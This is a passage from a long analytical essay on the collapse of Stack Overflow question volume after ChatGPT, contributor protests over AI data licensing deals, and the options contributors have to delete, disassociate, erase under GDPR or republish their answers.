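Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, when people asked about 207,000 questions. Published counts for July 2026 range from 1,175 to 1,442. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the highest count, from a query in early August. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported 1,304 in mid-August, and Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gave 1,175 by the end of October. All three used the Data Explorer, which leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count falls as people delete more of its questions. Deletion can't explain every difference, because Cornelißen's count for June is higher than PPC Land's. Cornelißen counted only 969 questions for September.

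PPC Land argues that the real fall is probably steeper, because people have had twelve years to delete questions from 2014. That is probably right, but it makes little difference because the measured fall is already more than 99%.

The yearly totals, also from PPC Land, show when the fall sped up:

| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak) | 2,183,926 | |
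| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

In October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community said that predictions of its death "make for compelling headlines", but that the knowledge is still there and people now reach it in other ways (quoted by Slashdot). This explanation fits the 64% of survey respondents who visit less often for simple questions. The survey had 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026), but people who fill in a Stack Overflow survey are probably more attached to the site than most programmers, so the share among all programmers may be higher.

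The reply is fair about reading, because a count of new questions doesn't measure how many people still use the old ones, directly or through a chatbot. But the reply doesn't explain who will write new answers. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) reports that many developers now see the site mainly as an archive, and an archive of programming advice goes out of date quickly.

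### The decline before ChatGPT

Between 2016 and 2022, the number of new questions fell by 39%. One common explanation is that the site treated newcomers badly. PPC Land mentions a study of 968 posts by new users, in which 49% were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. Such treatment can discourage people from asking again, even without chatbots.

Programmers also had other places to go. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, some began joining Discord and Telegram groups around 2020, where asking a question was more relaxed, while others learned from videos. Part of the decline may also have come from Stack Overflow's design. The founders wanted each question to exist only once, so fewer basic questions remained to ask as the site grew.

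This gradual decline alone might have reduced the site from 1.3 million questions a year to one million, but a fall to 109,000 within three years would have been very unlikely unless something else had changed.

### Asking a chatbot instead

Economists use the term substitution for people moving from a public site to an AI system. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured it by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have had less effect. Two were about mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then weak at. The other two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, aimed at countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT.

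They used a method called difference-in-differences. Their model, in words, is:

log(posts on a site in a given week) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0) + error

The site effect accounts for some sites being bigger than others, and the week effect accounts for events that affect all of them, such as Christmas. β measures the change on Stack Overflow that the other sites didn't share. The method works only if Stack Overflow would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other sites, and their records before ChatGPT suggest that it would have.

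Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer questions and answers than the comparison predicted, and 25% fewer by the end of that period. Its actual weekly total fell by about a third, from 60,000 to 40,000. The researchers treat 25% as a minimum because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, and the mathematics sites may also have lost posts to it.

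Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, and both beginners and people with more than a hundred earlier posts wrote less. This suggests that ChatGPT displaced more than easy, repetitive, low-value questions. The data end in May 2023, nine months before Stack Overflow announced a deal with an AI developer. Experienced people were already contributing less before they could object to such a deal, although some may have objected to AI developers training on their posts without paying.

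Another 2024 study, by Burtch and colleagues, found that daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12% and questions by more than 10%, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Burtch and colleagues found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming forums. They attributed the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit.

#### Which questions disappeared

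If people are asking chatbots instead, the questions that chatbots answer best should disappear first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, using more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to sort a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in popular subjects, which had the most existing posts for a model to learn from. The changes were also larger for more widely used programming languages.

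This is strong evidence for substitution, because someone angry with the company would have no particular reason to stop asking easy questions about popular tools but keep asking hard ones about obscure tools.

However, these are shares of a collapsing total. Applied to the whole site, they imply roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and around 2,000 in December 2025. Advanced questions have declined less steeply than easier ones, but their number has still fallen by nearly 90%.

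#### The people who answer

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) looked separately at people who mainly ask and people who mainly answer. Those who mainly answer were defined as users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT, with answers making up at least 80% of their posts. Only 2.2% of users fit this definition.

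After ChatGPT's release, these people each wrote about 0.2 fewer answers per week, compared with an average of nearly four at the start of the study, and the number kept falling. This is probably because they had fewer questions to answer. The study ends in November 2023, again before the deals, and has no comparison site, so other events that year could have contributed to the decline.

People who had mainly asked questions now posted fewer of them but, on average, more answers. That average rose even though 4,506 of these users stopped answering altogether and only 611 started. Their answers also became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

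Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland suggests another reason for experts to leave. In a working paper described by Huxiu, Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations left at an increasing rate from 2022, until they were leaving about as fast as everyone else. Ching thinks a careful answer no longer proves much about its author because anyone can get something similar from a chatbot. This would discourage experts even if the company had never sold their posts.

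#### How a site loses its helpers

Programs such as ChatGPT became useful partly by learning from Stack Overflow, and then gave people less reason to visit it. In 2015, Dario Taraborelli called this pattern the "paradox of reuse": the more useful a site's content is elsewhere, the fewer people visit the site and help maintain it. Wikipedia has the same problem when a search engine shows its facts on the results page.

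Fewer visitors also mean fewer votes and replies, which keep people contributing. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of votes in an experiment on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. The researchers secretly gave one or two upvotes to randomly chosen new questions, then compared the people who had asked them with other askers, 22,856 people in all. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those given an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. Those given an upvote were also slightly more likely to ask again. A second upvote had no additional effect.

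The effect on answering lasted at least twelve weeks. Much of it seems to have come from the extra attention an upvoted question receives. More people see the question, someone is more likely to answer it, and the asker then becomes more willing to help others. A programmer who gets the same help from a chatbot has nobody to return the favor to. This suggests that the site can lose future answerers because fewer people ask questions there, even if nobody is resentful.

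Still, some communities can win people back. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied 18 Stack Exchange sites that banned AI-written answers within months of ChatGPT's release. Compared with similar sites that had no ban, the sites with bans received 13% more questions. But the share of questions that got an accepted answer in the usual time fell by 3.3%, and both effects appeared only on sites outside science and technology. A ban may lead people to expect a human answer, which matters more to someone asking about a difficult family situation than to someone looking for a missing bracket in their code.

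### Google's AI answers and Reddit

Reddit has more of the questions that people want a human to answer, and Google's AI search products link to their sources. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied AI Overviews, the short summaries that Google puts above its search results. Google won't cite adult forums in these summaries but still lists them in ordinary results, so the researchers compared 70,683 general forums with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025.

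This study found that AI Overviews increased commenting, whereas earlier studies, mostly about chatbots, had tended to find that AI drew people away from the sites whose content it used. After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments on the general forums rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. There was no clear effect on the number of new posts. Forums about opinions and personal experience gained more than twice as many comments as forums about facts. Someone who wants to know the capital of France may need only the summary, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the discussion and join in.

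The comparison is imperfect because many adult forums consist mostly of pictures, and because anything else that brought readers mainly to the general forums would look like an effect of AI Overviews. On the other hand, Americans had already had the summaries for three months by the researchers' start date, which would tend to make their estimate too low.

The benefit may already be disappearing. Google's AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. When the researchers extended their data to December 2025, experience-based forums no longer had an extra advantage in the number of comments, and their extra advantage in the number of commenters had shrunk by 59%. This is consistent with Huffman's complaint in October 2026 that AI Mode sends nobody to Reddit.

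### Photographers whose pictures went into a training set

The most useful evidence on resentment comes from Unsplash, a photo website with about six million pictures by some 360,000 contributors. Most of the pictures are under a licence that lets anyone use them for free, even commercially. In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 of these pictures and explicitly allowed people to use it to train commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had a picture in this dataset with those who didn't.

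The way Unsplash chose the pictures makes this a natural experiment: events divided people into groups almost as a researcher would have done. Unsplash's head of data queried the database for nature pictures that the site's curators had featured, without specifying an order. The choice among suitable pictures therefore depended largely on how the database happened to store them. Neither a picture's age nor its popularity explained its place on the list. The photographers in the dataset were still better than average because curators had featured their work. The researchers therefore looked at how each group's behaviour changed over time.

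Photographers in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month. People with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly. But the photographers didn't post less on Instagram, so they evidently hadn't lost interest in photography.

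The new pictures also became less useful for training. The researchers compared the keywords of each upload with those of earlier pictures and found that uploads across the site were about 5% less varied and 30% less novel, mainly because different people were now uploading. They roughly estimated that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the rate of new uploads and tripled the number of very similar pictures within a year.

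#### How much photographs resemble answers

Both Unsplash photographers and Stack Exchange contributors had already allowed strangers to use their work commercially. Yet the photographers cut back when Unsplash made a dataset for AI developers, even though it contained only information about their pictures, such as keywords and colours, and anyone could already download the pictures. Telling contributors that they agreed to an open licence may therefore do little to keep them.

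Unsplash gave the dataset away, so the photographers weren't reacting to a sale. Contributors who dislike others making money from their work might react more strongly to a deal like Stack Overflow's.

In other ways photographers have more to lose than Stack Overflow contributors. Many of them earn money from pictures, and an image generator could take their customers. This seems to have worried them, since professionals reacted most and the effect grew as better image generators became widely known. Few people earn anything directly from a Stack Overflow answer. A programmer may fear that AI will take their job, but is less likely to save a ten-minute answer about a database for a paying client.

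Photographers can also move their work to another site more easily than people who answer questions. A photographer can post the same landscape on Instagram, while an answer to a particular person's question is of little use anywhere else. Photographers can also keep uploading whether or not anyone asks them to. On Stack Overflow, people can only answer the questions that others post, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in answers comes from any loss of goodwill and how much from having fewer questions to answer.

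Other studies of artists also leave the motive unclear. According to Peukert and colleagues, contributors to the art site DeviantArt published 22% less after the site added an image generator. They may have resented the tool or thought nobody would notice their work among its output.

#### What contributors say

Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 about sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Many increasingly relied on AI because it was convenient, but still asked other people when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when they needed an answer they could trust. Some interviewees wanted a system where people get help from AI in private and later share a checked version with the community.

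The researchers conclude that the sites' own responses to AI, including new ways of making money, may speed up the decline by violating the reciprocity that people expect. People help partly because they feel that others would do the same for them, and a company that sells their help may weaken that feeling.

This is a plausible account of how resentment could work, but it doesn't measure the effect. The sample came largely from notices on the sites, survey-exchange websites and the researchers' university. People also may not do what they say they will. About half of the Reddit app users who threatened to leave in 2023 stayed.

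### Why it is hard to isolate the deals

A study of how the deals affected contributions would have to separate their effect from that of other events at the time. On 6 May 2024 Stack Overflow announced its agreement with OpenAI. A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a much better model that was free to use. Google launched AI Overviews across the United States the next day, and two days after that Reddit announced its own deal with OpenAI. If somebody stopped posting on Stack Overflow that month, we can't tell why from the date alone.

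The Unsplash dataset included only some photographers' pictures, but Stack Overflow's deal seems to have covered everybody's public posts, so there is no obvious group of unaffected contributors to compare them with. Comparing Stack Overflow with another site doesn't solve the problem, because AI doesn't affect every site equally. Reddit was also gaining many new readers from Google at the time, which could have hidden the departure of some contributors.

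The research described so far doesn't settle whether the deals led people to contribute less. Scholtz and colleagues analysed what people wrote about Stack Overflow's deals, but didn't measure whether they posted less afterwards. Kim and colleagues' data end in 2023. Han and colleagues' data include the months after the deals, but they studied the effect of AI on the questions and didn't try to isolate the effect of the announcements. In the Reddit study, the deal with OpenAI presumably affected general and adult forums alike, so any effect would cancel out when the two are compared.

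Looking at answers separately from questions would help distinguish protest from a switch to chatbots, because resentful experts would post fewer answers, but people who are satisfied with ChatGPT stop asking questions on the site. If experts left in protest, the share of questions that go unanswered should rise, but it would rise anyway because the remaining questions are harder. Researchers would need to compare questions of similar difficulty, ideally in subjects where chatbots were not improving much.

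Even without such a study, it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit on how much of the fall resentment could explain. Suppose the deals halved the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, matching the largest effect that Peukert and colleagues estimated. This probably overstates the effect, since people who need help have less reason to stay away on principle than people who give it. Without the deals, there would have been about 218,000 questions in 2025 instead of 109,000, still 84% fewer than in 2022. Even on this assumption, most of the fall has other causes.

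Resentment can still matter, because a site with a thousand questions a month can't easily spare the few people able to answer them. The same limit is also a poor guide to Reddit, where contributions haven't collapsed and losing even a tenth of them would be serious.

### Whether contributors can bargain by withholding work

Vincent and colleagues argued in 2021 that volunteers have "data leverage" over technology companies because the companies depend on them. AI developers need what people write, so if enough people refused to write more, the developers or the sites that supply them would have to offer better terms. Developers did depend on volunteers' writing. Wachs and colleagues note that The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, contains about 3.4 times as much text from Stack Exchange as from Wikipedia.

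Stack Overflow has gone through something like an unplanned test of this idea. New questions have fallen by 99%, more than any boycott could hope to achieve, yet neither the company nor OpenAI has announced a payment to contributors. Over the same years, AI systems have become far better at programming. AI developers kept the archive, which contributors had licensed irrevocably, and could also use manuals and public code.

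AI developers also have their own users' conversations, which may be the most important replacement for public posts. When a chatbot's suggestion fails, the programmer often comes back and says so, and the chatbot's developer can learn from that. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that these exchanges belong to the AI companies, so a developer with many users gains data its competitors can't download. In 2024 the researchers expected the shortage of public posts to limit future models. So far it hasn't stopped models from improving rapidly at programming, though it may matter more for new tools that people haven't written much about.

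Wachs and colleagues conclude that in practice "the leverage runs in the other direction". The site needs visitors and contributors, while the AI developers who used its text can manage for a long time without new posts.

Contributors also can't easily withhold answers from AI developers alone. If any programmer can read an answer, an AI developer can probably get it too. A contributor who wants to keep new work from OpenAI therefore has to keep it from everyone, which first hurts the people who need help.

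A silent boycott is easy to overlook. Activity has been falling for a long time, so if two hundred experts stop answering in protest, the company will see only a slightly larger drop and may well blame ChatGPT. The moderators who went on strike in 2023 avoided this problem by publishing their demands.

People with rare knowledge have the most to bargain with. Kim and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of questions from people who had previously mainly answered questions were on subjects with entirely new tags, compared with 1.9% from those who had mainly asked. Experts who first understand a new database may be able to get something from a company that wants their answers. But few contributors are in this position, and the database's maker can always answer the questions itself.

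Contributors have better prospects on Reddit, which earns most of its money from people reading and discussing new posts. If its users cut back as much as the Unsplash photographers did, the company would lose advertising and much of what its AI customers pay for. But it would be hard to get enough of them to do this, because even the departures after the 2023 protests made no measurable difference to Reddit's largest forums.

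## Deleting answers and removing one's name

A contributor who stops writing leaves years of old answers behind, and the company can go on selling access to them. Some contributors therefore try to take the answers back, or at least to take their names off them. They can try four things:

- *Deleting a post* hides it from most readers.
- *Overwriting a post* means editing it until nothing useful is left, for example by replacing an answer with a protest message.
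- *Closing an account* removes the contributor's profile, but most of the posts stay online without a name.
- *Disassociation* removes the name from particular posts and leaves the account open.

On Stack Exchange, none of these ends anyone's permission to use the text, because the licences are irrevocable.

### What an author can delete on Stack Exchange

Authors can usually delete a post by clicking a link underneath it. The deletion FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange lists the main exceptions:

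- Authors can't delete an answer that the asker has accepted.
- They can't delete a question that has several answers or an upvoted one, or one that other questions duplicate.
- They can normally delete only five of their own posts a day.

The second rule protects other people's work, because deleting a question also deletes every answer to it. The daily limit is meant to stop "rage quitting", when someone leaves in anger and tries to delete everything they posted.

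An author can also get into trouble for deletions that the software allows. Under the FAQ's rules, deleting even one useful post may count as vandalism, and people who keep doing it risk suspension. The software alerts moderators when someone deletes a large part of their own work, whether in a week or over several months. A moderator can restore any post alone. Otherwise, restoring one takes three votes from users with high reputations, according to Stack Overflow's *Why and how are some answers deleted?* The site doesn't discourage every deletion, though, and awards a badge called Disciplined to people who delete a post of their own with a score of 3 or more.

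A deleted post normally stays on the company's servers. It disappears from search results and from later data dumps, and most people who follow a link to it get an error page. The author, staff, moderators and users with at least 10,000 reputation points (2,000 on some smaller sites) can still read it. If the post had a score of at least 3 and was online for 60 days, its author keeps the reputation it earned.

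### The protest of May 2024

Contributors complained in the thread where Stack Overflow announced its agreement with OpenAI, and some also overwrote their answers in protest. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one of them: "I hate this. I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one." They overwrote answers instead of deleting them because many popular answers are accepted ones, which contributors can edit but not delete.

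In the best-known case, Ben, a designer at Epic Games, replaced several highly rated answers with a protest message, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. Moderators restored the posts within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Such edits are easy to reverse because Stack Overflow keeps every earlier version of a post.

*Stack Overflow is feeding programmers’ answers to AI* quotes a message from Ben, who wrote that the deal "steals the labour of everyone who contributed to Stack Overflow" and that nobody could opt out. It also quotes the moderators' reply that posts become "part of the collective efforts" of everyone who has worked on them, and that people should remove them only "under extraordinary circumstances".

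Other sites on the network were stricter. On Server Fault, a site for people who run computer systems, the moderator yagmoth555 wrote that staff had told moderators to suspend protesters for 30 days for a first offence, without a warning, because undoing so many edits takes a long time. Yagmoth555 thought vandalism was a poor form of protest because the data dumps and the Internet Archive already had most of the answers. The moderator sent suspended users to the company's privacy request form.

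Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the Associated Press that the protesters' conduct was "not acceptable behavior" and put their number in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users (ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*). This comparison understates the protest, because nearly all of those users only read the site. A few hundred people with popular answers can do noticeable damage, which is presumably why staff wanted to act without warnings.

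The protesters felt they had no other option. The company hadn't consulted them, it didn't offer an opt-out, and complaining on Meta hadn't changed anything. The overwritten answers did at least get the dispute into the press. The protesters also won some sympathy from the volunteer moderators of OpenAI's own developer forum, who opposed "unfairly banning longstanding contributors" in *Solidarity Protest For the Stack Overflow community* and asked OpenAI to explain how it credits and uses their posts.

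I think the moderators were right to restore the posts. Deleting a good answer hurts programmers who need it to fix a broken program, and other people have often helped to improve that answer. Deletion has very little effect on OpenAI, which has had copies for years.

The suspensions are harder to defend. The deletion rules were already in place by July 2018, when a user complained under the FAQ about being unable to delete an answer. But according to yagmoth555, staff gave the instruction to skip the warning specifically for this protest. Someone who had helped strangers for ten years and then spoiled three answers in anger could have been warned first.

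### Removing a name

Contributors can ask the company for disassociation through the contact link on the page. According to the disassociation FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the company then shows the author as "anon" and removes the author's connection to the answer from its internal records. It also takes the author's name off their comments under the answer.

An author loses more by removing their name from a post than by deleting it. The company takes back all the reputation the post earned, and perhaps some badges. Because the software no longer links the post to the author, they stop getting notifications about it, and other people may have to approve their edits. They presumably can't delete it any more. A contributor who wants an answer gone is therefore better off trying deletion first.

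The company removes authors' names from posts on request, partly because Creative Commons licences require it. According to Creative Commons, as quoted in the FAQ, an author who dislikes how somebody has used a work can have "the attribution information" removed on request. Under version 4.0 this includes unmodified copies. Older versions are narrower, but the company follows the same procedure for every post.

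The clause also applies to others who republish answers. ArtOfCode, one of Codidact's founders, says that Codidact will remove an author's name from posts copied there but won't delete them, because the licence allows it to keep them (ArtOfCode). Contributors who prefer a non-profit site such as Codidact therefore have no more power to withdraw their text there than on Stack Exchange.

Names are harder to remove from old data dumps. A commenter asked in 2018 how leaving them there could comply with the licence. Version 4.0 requires removal only as far as is "reasonably practicable", and Stack Exchange can't change files that thousands of people may already have downloaded. The author could ask each person who republishes a dump to remove the name, but would first have to find those people.

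Closing an account removes the contributor's name from all their posts. The company waits 24 hours in case the contributor reconsiders, then makes their posts anonymous and revokes the votes they cast, according to Stack Apps' *How do I delete my account?*, a help page on one of the network's smaller sites. Anyone who wants to leave the whole network has to send a separate request. The software also deletes most of the contributor's posts that have negative scores, so someone who leaves in protest may still leave the company their good answers.

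Kathy Reid, a technologist who had answered questions about speech recognition, left after the OpenAI deal. Reid, who had already left Reddit, asked the company for disassociation and announced the closure of the account. Reid had contributed because the open licence made the answers a public good, and objected that OpenAI would use them without credit and sell the result back to the people who wrote them.

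Disassociation is an understandable reaction, but it is an odd remedy for missing credit. If a chatbot now looks up one of Reid's answers and links to it, readers will find a page without Reid's name, and the chatbot will have complied with the licence. Disassociation suits people who no longer want a connection with the company or are worried about their privacy, but it doesn't help those who want recognition.

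### The right to erasure

Some contributors have told Stack Overflow to remove everything they posted. In April 2024, a month before the OpenAI deal, one of them complained through the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles disputes between customers and businesses. In the exchange, which the bureau published, the contributor denied ever having given Stack Overflow permission to use any licence. The company replied that anyone who uses the site accepts its terms, and that "the user is not entitled to have their entire contribution history removed". The contributor answered, "I just posted answers to help people," and formally revoked permission. The company then said that several years of use had bound the contributor to the licence, and that there was no permission to revoke.

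European law gives contributors a different argument, which protesters used in May 2024. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some situations. Stack Overflow tells its users that they have this right, but there is disagreement over what it covers.

The company applies the erasure requirement to profiles, email addresses and similar information, but not to answers. It says on its help page that "there is no such erasure requirement as it relates to user-generated content", because the terms of service govern that content. This reasoning isn't very convincing. Permission to copy a text under a copyright licence doesn't determine whether the text is personal data, and people can't sign away their GDPR rights by accepting a website's terms.

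The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which covers a good deal of writing. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his failed exam paper. It held that a candidate's written answers are personal data because they show what the candidate knows and how they reason. A Stack Overflow answer under somebody's name shows much the same about its author. Stack Overflow's *Privacy Policy* (2025) also supports treating answers as personal data, since it mentions "question and answer content" under the heading "Identity Data".

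A better argument for the company is that it can remove the author's name. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, and an explanation of how to sort a list reveals very little about an unknown author. But the answer isn't anonymous if its author can still be identified. Anyone can search for a sentence from it in an old data dump and find who wrote it. The disassociation FAQ says that removing a name "certainly doesn't make it impossible to track down who originally wrote it".

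Even if an anonymised answer is still personal data, its author may not be able to have it erased. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, and a regulator would have to weigh the author's reasons against the interests of readers. I expect most requests to erase programming answers to fail that test. Someone who described their own illness or a family dispute on one of the network's other sites would have a much stronger case. In its privacy policy, the company offers to help users remove personal data they no longer want online, so it might agree to take out such details without a dispute.

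If a contributor did win, Stack Overflow would have to erase the data. The GDPR would also require it to tell those it had passed the data to, which could include OpenAI and Google, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

The company says it answers requests within a month, and contributors can take a refusal to the data-protection authority in Britain or their EU country. No authority seems to have published a decision on a request to erase Stack Exchange answers. Brazil's authority acted on a related question in July 2024, when it banned Meta from training its models on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day it disobeyed, as ABC News reported. The authority let Meta resume at the end of August, after the company promised to inform users better and let them object. That case was about future training, so it gives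 little indication of whether anyone must erase posts already published.

### Moral rights

In many countries, authors also have moral rights, which they keep even if they sell the copyright. These usually include the right to be named and the right to object to changes that damage their reputation. The United States grants moral rights only for certain works of visual art, so they don't cover answers there.

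A few countries let authors withdraw a work after publication. French law allows this if the author first compensates whoever holds the rights to use the work, but it excludes software, which might include the code in an answer. German law lets an author revoke permission to use a work that no longer reflects their convictions, again in return for compensation. A contributor who objects to AI developers using their answer about a database error would find it hard to persuade a court that their convictions have changed, because they still agree with what the answer says.

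CC BY-SA 4.0 makes such claims even harder. Authors who use it agree, as far as the law allows, not to assert their moral rights where these would prevent people from using the work as the licence permits. An author could perhaps still object if a chatbot attributed dangerous advice to them, but that complaint would be about false attribution and wouldn't remove the original answer.

Stack Exchange removes a post if someone else owns the copyright and files a formal notice under American copyright law. An employer, for example, can have its code taken down if a programmer posted it without permission. An owner whose work was posted without permission therefore has a more reliable way to remove it than a contributor who regrets writing a lawful answer.

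### How deletion works on Reddit

Reddit's users have more freedom to delete. They can remove their own posts and comments, and according to ABC News the company hasn't tried to punish people who did so in protest. But under Reddit's *Privacy Policy* (2026), closing an account removes the username and leaves the posts visible "unless you first delete the specific content".

Reddit also promises that deletions will apply to companies that license its data. It published a public content policy in May 2024, a week before it announced its deal with OpenAI. The policy forbids licensees to use deleted posts or comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* reports, citing Reddit's complaint against Anthropic, that licensees must use an interface called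 the Compliance API, which notifies them when a user has deleted something.

Such a system can work well for retrieval. When a licensee learns that a post is gone, it can remove its stored copy so that its chatbot no longer finds the post. It can also leave the post out of the training text for its next model. However, Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* points out that nobody will retrain an existing model each time a Reddit user deletes a comment. The blog post warns against implying to users that AI models can't use their deleted posts.

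Reddit uses this gap against Anthropic, which has no licence. According to The Decoder, Reddit argues that without a licence or a connection to the Compliance API, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts are still in Claude. It wants the court to make Anthropic delete every model and dataset that contains Reddit content. Anthropic, quoted by UNB, "disagrees with Reddit's claims". Reddit is right that an unlicensed scraper doesn't know what users have deleted since its last visit. But a licence wouldn't let anyone confirm what is in a model either, because the Compliance API reports changes on Reddit and can't inspect a model.

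Deleted posts also survive in archives. For years researchers and moderators relied on Pushshift, an independent collection of Reddit data. Reagle writes in *On TheoryOfReddit* that Pushshift struggled to keep up with removal requests, and that some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. This was one of the reasons given when Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023.

People delete Reddit posts even when they wrote them under a pseudonym or from a throwaway account, one opened for only a few posts (Reagle, *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, 2023). Most of the people Reagle interviewed weren't very worried about copies elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies with their identity or their other activity. A contributor who objects to AI developers using their answers cares more about removing the text than the name, and removing the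 text is much harder, on Reddit too.

### Trying each route with 300 answers

Suppose Claire, who lives in France, wrote 300 answers on Stack Overflow in 2012. The askers accepted 110 of them, and four others have negative scores. Claire now wants OpenAI to stop using her answers.

Claire starts by trying to delete her answers. The software blocks deletion of the 110 accepted ones. Deleting the other 190 at five a day would take 38 days, and the software will probably alert the moderators long before then. Moderators restore the useful answers and may suspend the account.

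Claire then overwrites the accepted answers with a protest message. If the moderators respond as they did in May 2024, they will restore the old text within hours and suspend Claire for a week to a month.

Claire can ask to be disassociated from any of the 300 answers, but would lose the reputation those answers earned. The FAQ also warns that people who repeatedly make such requests in bad faith risk suspension. Closing the account is simpler. This deletes the four answers with negative scores and leaves the other 296 up without Claire's name.

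Finally, Claire sends a request for erasure. The company deletes the email address and other account details, and may remove a sentence in which Claire mentioned a former employer. It refuses to delete the answers. Claire can complain to the French data-protection authority, but the outcome would be uncertain. The French right of withdrawal looks even less promising, because most of the answers contain code.

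| What Claire does | What the site shows afterwards | What later data dumps contain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes an answer, and nobody restores it | Nothing, except to Claire, staff, moderators and users with high reputations | Nothing |
| Overwrites an answer | The protest message until somebody reverses it, then the old text | The old text, and both edits in the post's history |
| Has an answer disassociated | The answer, by "anon" | The answer without Claire's name |
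| Closes the account | 296 answers without a name | The same 296 answers |

Dumps made before Claire's requests still contain all 300 answers with Claire's name, and so do many copies on other websites. Even if a deletion lasts, a chatbot that searches the web may find one of the copies.

A model that has already trained on the answers won't change unless its developer retrains it without them, which would be enormously expensive to do for one contributor. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. These work best for something distinctive, such as a passage the model can reproduce. The model also learned most of what it got from Claire about a common error from hundreds of other people, so removing her answers would hardly change its answers to other programmers.

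## Republishing answers and starting a rival site

Contributors who can't withdraw an answer can still republish it elsewhere. One person can put their own answers on a blog in an afternoon without asking permission. CC BY-SA also allows anyone to fork a Stack Exchange site, which means copying the whole site and continuing it elsewhere. But a fork also needs readers, writers and moderators, who are much harder to move than the text.

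### Taking one's own answers elsewhere

A contributor can copy and paste a few Stack Exchange answers by hand. To collect more, they can download all their posts on a site through the API, or search for their user number in the Data Explorer and download the results. AMtwo considers the API better for looking up particular posts and the data dump better for analysing large numbers of them. In *How can I migrate Stack Overflow data into Discourse?*, a thread about a forum program, one user describes fetching posts through the API, reformatting them and importing them into a new forum. Another has a script that copies posts to a blog, but finds that pasting by hand works just as well for a small number.

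These methods normally give the latest version of an answer, which may include other people's edits. The author should find the last version that is entirely their own in the edit history. If somebody later added a useful paragraph, the author can leave it out, explain the same fix in their own words, or keep the paragraph under CC BY-SA and credit its writer. The question belongs to the person who asked it, so it is simplest to summarise the problem in a sentence or two.

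Authors can publish their own text on any terms they like, because the permissions they gave the company and the public are non-exclusive. A looser licence can help readers. If Marta republishes her twenty lines of code under the MIT License, a programmer can put them in a commercial product without worrying about share-alike. A stricter licence achieves little for an old answer, since the same text is still on Stack Exchange under CC BY-SA.

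Reddit users can request a copy of their data, including their posts and comments. Many comments make little sense without the conversation around them, but a commenter has no right to republish the question or anyone else's replies. Quora writers can copy their answers by hand, and those in Europe can also request a copy of their personal data under the GDPR.

A republished answer also has to compete in search results with the original, which is usually on a much better-known site, so it is worth improving the answer before posting it again. Codidact gives the same advice to people who bring questions over from Stack Exchange, in *How to import my StackExchange questions into Codidact?*. Codidact has no import tool, so they have to move each post by hand anyway.

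### How to fork a site lawfully

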